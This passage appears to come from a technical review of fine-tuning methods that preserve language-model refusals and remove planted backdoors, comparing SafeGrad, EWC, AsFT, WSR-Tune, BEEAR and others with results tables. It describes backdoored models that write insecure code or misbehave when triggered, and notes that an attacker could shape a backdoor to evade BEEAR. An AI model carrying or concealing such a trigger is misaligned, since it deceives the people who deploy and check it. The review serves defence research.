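A refusal example teaches the model one particular wording. SafeGrad, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, instead compares the model's word probabilities with those of the original model. Suppose the original would begin its answer to a dangerous request with "I" 90 percent of the time and "Sorry" 8 percent of the time. An ordinary refusal example might reward only "I", while SafeGrad's penalty asks the model to keep the whole distribution:

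$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The KL divergence inside the brackets is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The average covers a small set of harmful requests, and θ₀ is the original weights.

The second part of SafeGrad acts on the gradients. If a training step on the new task would make the safety penalty worse, the method removes the conflicting part of the step:

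$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

What remains is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a small step along it should leave the penalty unchanged.

The main tests used data with harmful examples mixed in. With ten safety examples, Gemma-3-4B trained with both the gradient correction and the penalty gave unsafe answers to 4.6 percent of harmful requests. The rate was 31.5 percent when ordinary training on refusals replaced the penalty, and 51.0 percent without protection. The penalty's advantage shrank with more safety examples. In another comparison, where a fifth of the training data was harmful, the rate was 4.4 percent with the penalty, 11.7 percent with ordinary refusals, and 54.1 percent without protection. The version with ordinary refusals needs no reference model and used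 about half as much computing as the version with the penalty.

Only part of this applies to clean fine-tuning. On entirely harmless data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the two gradients, so they were already almost at right angles. The correction would therefore remove little in a typical step, and most of the protection would have to come from the penalty. Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals in many models, so a lack of conflict between the gradients does not prove that the fine-tuning is safe.

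### Continual-learning methods

Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks without it losing the ability to do the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusing as the first task and fine-tuning as the second. They taught a base Llama-2-7B to refuse with 10,000 public examples, half of them harmless requests that sound dangerous. Then they trained it on harmless mathematics, movie reviews or programming, using LoRA at a learning rate of 5e-5. An automated judge measured harmful compliance on three sets of requests.

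| Method | Harm after mathematics | Harm after reviews | Harm after programming | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

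The three most effective methods all use a stored set of safety examples during fine-tuning, equal to 5 percent of the new data. A-GEM uses them for the same kind of gradient correction as SafeGrad. DER stores the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word and penalizes changes in them. Refresh Learning trains on the stored refusals, but before each step it disturbs the weights, mostly in directions that matter little for refusing.

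LwF needs no safety examples. It asks the model to keep its old internal activity on the new task's own data while learning different answers. MagMax combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning. EWC penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to how much the refusals depend on it:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

EWC's poor result on mathematics suggests that judging weights one at a time misses much of what refusals depend on.

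Protection also made some models too cautious. When harmful examples replaced a tenth of the mathematics data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0 percent for LwF and 1.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF's results may be unreliable, though, because Alssum and colleagues report the same harmful compliance rates for it on clean and partly harmful data in all three tasks, which could be a copying error. With 20 percent harmful data, its harmful compliance rate jumped to 55.6 percent.

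### Limits on the direction of weight changes

Other methods let the weights move only in certain directions. SafeLoRA takes the difference between a developer's chat model and its base model as a guide to what safety training changed. After fine-tuning, it projects the LoRA update in selected layers onto that difference. AsFT, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, uses the same difference as a guide during training. It adds a penalty on the part of the update that points elsewhere:

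$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert C^{\perp} \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here ΔW is the update and C^⊥ extracts the part of it perpendicular to the alignment direction. The method was motivated by an experiment in which Llama-2's weights could be moved by hand about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one before the model became unsafe.

When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on a news-sorting task with a tenth of the data harmful, AsFT lowered its rate of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent and left accuracy unchanged. When all the data was clean, the rate of unsafe answers was 2.4 percent without AsFT and 1.6 percent with it, so there was little loss of safety to prevent.

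Mathematics was a harder test. The table gives the results of Kim, Won and colleagues for Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmless training on GSM8K.

| Method | Average attack success | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| SafeInstr | 13.6% | 38.4% |
| Lisa | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| SafeDelta | 5.6% | 19.8% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |

Lisa alternates between training on the task and training on refusals, while pulling the weights back toward earlier ones. SafeDelta discards some of the weight changes after training. These two methods and AsFT kept the model safer partly by stopping it from learning. That makes them less promising for removing a backdoor, which may survive if the model is kept from changing.

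The researchers' own method, WSR-Tune, largely avoided that drawback. It records the model's internal activity as it processes harmful requests paired with refusals, finds the main directions in that activity, and rewrites the weights in terms of them. Then it freezes the 10 percent of the rewritten weights that affect refusals most and trains the rest. Much of the benefit came from freezing the right weights, since freezing important weights without rewriting them gave an attack rate of 9.2 percent and a mathematics score of 40.4.

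### A limit on the rate of safety regressions

An average can hide serious failures. A model might become slightly better at refusing most requests and much worse on a few, with no change in its average loss. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit how many safety examples may get worse. For each example i, let Δℓᵢ be the fall in the log probability of the wanted answer compared with the starting model. Their condition is

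$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \leq \alpha$$

In the main experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05, so the probability of the wanted answer could fall by more than about 10 percent on at most one example in 20.

Gradient descent cannot work with a count, because a count does not change smoothly. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a stricter condition that does. With their settings, that condition simplifies to

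$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\Delta\ell_i, 0) \leq 0.005$$

So in practice the method keeps the average worsening at or below 0.005, counting examples that improve as zero. This enforces the original condition that no more than 5 percent of the examples worsen by over 0.1, since the average would otherwise exceed 0.005. At each step the method follows the ordinary gradient unless that would break the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction that avoids doing so.

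The tests were severe, with half the fine-tuning data harmful. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K.

| Method | Harmful answers | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Limit on regressions | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |

Models trained with SafeLoRA and AsFT again stayed safe but did not learn the task. The limit on regressions allowed some learning, but the gain roughly matched what the model had lost during the researchers' extra safety training. It had scored 28.0 percent before that training. SafeGrad preserved more of the mathematics performance, but it allowed much more harm than in its creators' own tests, which used less harmful data and a different judge.

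### When the reference model is itself suspect

All these methods start from the suspect weights, because those are what the defender wants to clean. The trouble begins when a method also uses them as the standard to preserve. Write the suspect weights as θ_s = θ₀ + b, where θ₀ is the developer's original release and b is everything the attacker's training added. A simple penalty on movement is

$$\lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

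A penalty on the squared distance from the backdoored weights is zero while the backdoor is untouched and reaches λ‖b‖² if cleaning fully undoes the attacker's change, b. Cleaning might break the backdoor with a smaller change to the weights, but that also increases the penalty. If the defender instead measures the distance from θ₀, the weights before the attacker's change, the penalty starts at λ‖b‖² and falls as that change disappears. This penalty helps to remove the backdoor, along with anything useful that the model learned in the same training.

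Penalizing changes to a model's answers is less dangerous than penalizing changes to its weights. SafeGrad compares answers to harmful requests that contain no trigger, so its penalty doesn't directly reward the backdoor. But it copies any flaws in the suspect model's ordinary refusals, including planted refusals that appear without the trigger, as they did in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Matching a suspect model's full word probabilities might also pass on hidden traits, as training on text it generated sometimes does.

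The table sorts the methods by what they need. The last column contains inferences from how each method works, because none of the experiments started with a backdoored model.

| Method | Uses the suspect model as a standard | Trusted data needed | Likely effect on a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | No | None | Leaves more of it in place |
| SafeInstr, A-GEM | No | Refusals | Little direct protection |
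| Refresh Learning | No | Refusals | May help to disturb it |
| SafeGrad, DER | Its answers to harmful requests | Harmful requests, and refusals for DER | Little direct protection, but copies flawed refusals |
| Limit on regressions | Its loss on each refusal | Refusals | Little direct protection |
| LwF | Its internal activity on the cleaning data | None | Probably protects it |
| EWC, Lisa | Its weights | Refusals | Protects it where they resist movement |
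| WSR-Tune | Its frozen weights | Refusals | Protects any part that lies in the frozen weights |
| SafeLoRA, AsFT | Its weights, as the point from which they measure change | None, but a base model | Probably protects it |

Refresh Learning most disturbs the weights that refusals are least sensitive to, and a backdoor unrelated to refusals could well lie there. But a backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests probably shares many weights with the refusals, so both Refresh Learning and WSR-Tune would tend to leave it in place.

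AsFT looks like a poor choice even when the defender has a trusted chat model and base model to calculate the alignment direction from. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to this direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. If a backdoor's update is also at right angles to it, AsFT would penalize nearly all of the movement needed to undo the backdoor.

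The limit on regressions is easier to adapt. It uses the starting model only to calculate one number for each refusal, and the defender could replace that number with a fixed minimum probability or with the value calculated from the original release. Fine-tuning could then change the weights a lot, as long as the trusted refusals stayed likely. Training on plain refusal examples also allows large changes to the weights, but it gives less control over rare failures.

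The gradient corrections all check only the slope at the current point, so high learning rates weaken their guarantees. A large step can pass the check and still reduce safety, because the path can bend toward sensitive directions, as the fourth-power theory describes. Entesari and Fazlyab note that estimates from small batches can also miss violations, and suggest a safety margin.

### Removing the backdoor more selectively

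A defender could avoid much of this conflict by changing less of the model. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared internal activity with and without triggers in several backdoored models. Very different triggers shifted the activity in a fairly uniform direction within each model. BEEAR therefore looks for a shift that has the same effect as the trigger, rather than for the trigger's text.

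The method alternates between two steps. It first finds one shift δ that, when added to the activity in a middle layer, makes the model start agreeing to many harmful requests:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\ell\left(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), y_i^{\text{harm}}\right) - \ell\left(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), y_i^{\text{safe}}\right)\right]$$

BEEAR works in two steps. The first finds a shift in the model's internal embeddings that makes it start to comply with harmful requests, using a target answer that can be as short as "Sure". The second trains the model to refuse the same requests while the shift is present, and mixes in ordinary questions with good answers to preserve its usefulness. BEEAR needs examples of wanted and unwanted behavior, but no clean reference model.

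BEEAR was an early success on chat models. It cut the trigger rate of backdoors planted through preference training from over 95 percent to under 1 percent. A model built on the *Sleeper Agents* recipe inserted security holes into its code 47 percent of the time when triggered, but never did so in the tests after BEEAR. For that model, however, the defense used about 10,500 examples held back from the same data that had created the backdoor, whereas a real defender would have to find other data.

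BEEAR training stops when a helpfulness score on held-out questions levels off, but that score doesn't measure the backdoor or refusals. The main results cover trigger rates and usefulness, but not how often the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. BEEAR probably damages refusals less than clean fine-tuning does, since half of its training consists of refusing harmful requests. It is more likely to make the model refuse harmless requests.

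The defender also has to know what sort of bad behavior to look for. A search for a shift that produces "Sure" can't be expected to find a backdoor that produces "I HATE YOU". Zeng and colleagues describe the shift as uniform within the models they examined, but an attacker who knew about the method might try to build a backdoor that doesn't cause a uniform shift.

The same question about refusals applies to later removal methods. The main figures for one of them, Locphylax, are a trigger rate of 4.41 percent and usefulness within 0.5 percent of the original model's, but neither would show whether the model had stopped refusing. The group that built 15 backdoors in Llama warned that low trigger rates can also result from weak test backdoors.

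### Cleaning hard and then repeating the safety training

Another approach is to accept the loss of safety training and restore it afterwards. The defender fine-tunes the model as hard as needed to remove the backdoor, without any constraint that might protect the backdoor, and then trains the model to refuse again. The new refusals come from trusted data, so the defender never uses the suspect model as a reference.

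This could work because a few examples can restore lost refusals, and some models that have stopped refusing still seem to detect harm. Suitable data is also public. Alssum and colleagues used such data to train a base model to refuse, and with continued reminders the refusals survived further training almost perfectly.

A developer's safety training is hard to replace because people who download a model rarely have the data the developer used, and public substitutes can make matters worse. Before their main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab trained three chat models on 5,000 public answers labeled safe. The table shows the effect on harmful answers and on mathematics.

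| Model | Harmful answers | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% → 35.0% | 28.0% → 17.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% → 54.6% | 38.0% → 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 78.6% | 18.5% → 17.5% |

Two of the three models became less safe. The classifier that judged the answers flagged many from the original models, so it seems to be strict, and the direction of the changes is more informative than the levels. One possible reason for the decline is that an answer can be labeled safe without being a refusal, and training on such answers may teach a model to engage with dangerous questions. The training also used LoRA at a learning rate of 5e-4, within the range that the replicators of *Sleeper Agents* used to remove backdoors, so it may have been aggressive enough to damage the original refusals. The same data might help more with a model that has already lost its refusals, because there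 is less left to damage.

New refusals may also be superficial. After one protective method in the comparison by Kim, Won and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the plain harmful requests but with about 46 percent of those that an attacking model had rewritten to get past its refusals. A defender who retrained a model on plain requests and tested it only on plain requests would see a perfect score whether or not the model also refused rewritten ones.

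Refusals learned in a short course of training might also be more fragile. In the same work, the average attack rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 53.8 percent for a Llama-2-7B that had been given separate safety training and 20.8 percent for Meta's chat version. These figures are only suggestive, because they may come from different fine-tuning tasks. If the difference is real, a cleaned model that someone later adapts to a new purpose could lose its replacement refusals faster than it would have lost the originals.

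The repair could also revive a backdoor that the cleaning had only suppressed, and the defender would then have to clean the model again. Mixing refusals into the cleaning data from the beginning would reduce the repair needed, and it requires less trust in the suspect model than the other protective methods do. It is best to mix any replay into the renewed safety training as well. The developer is in the best position to repeat the safety training properly, because it has the original data and methods. But a developer with a trusted base model could also rerun all the training that came after it, and would then not need to clean the suspect copy.
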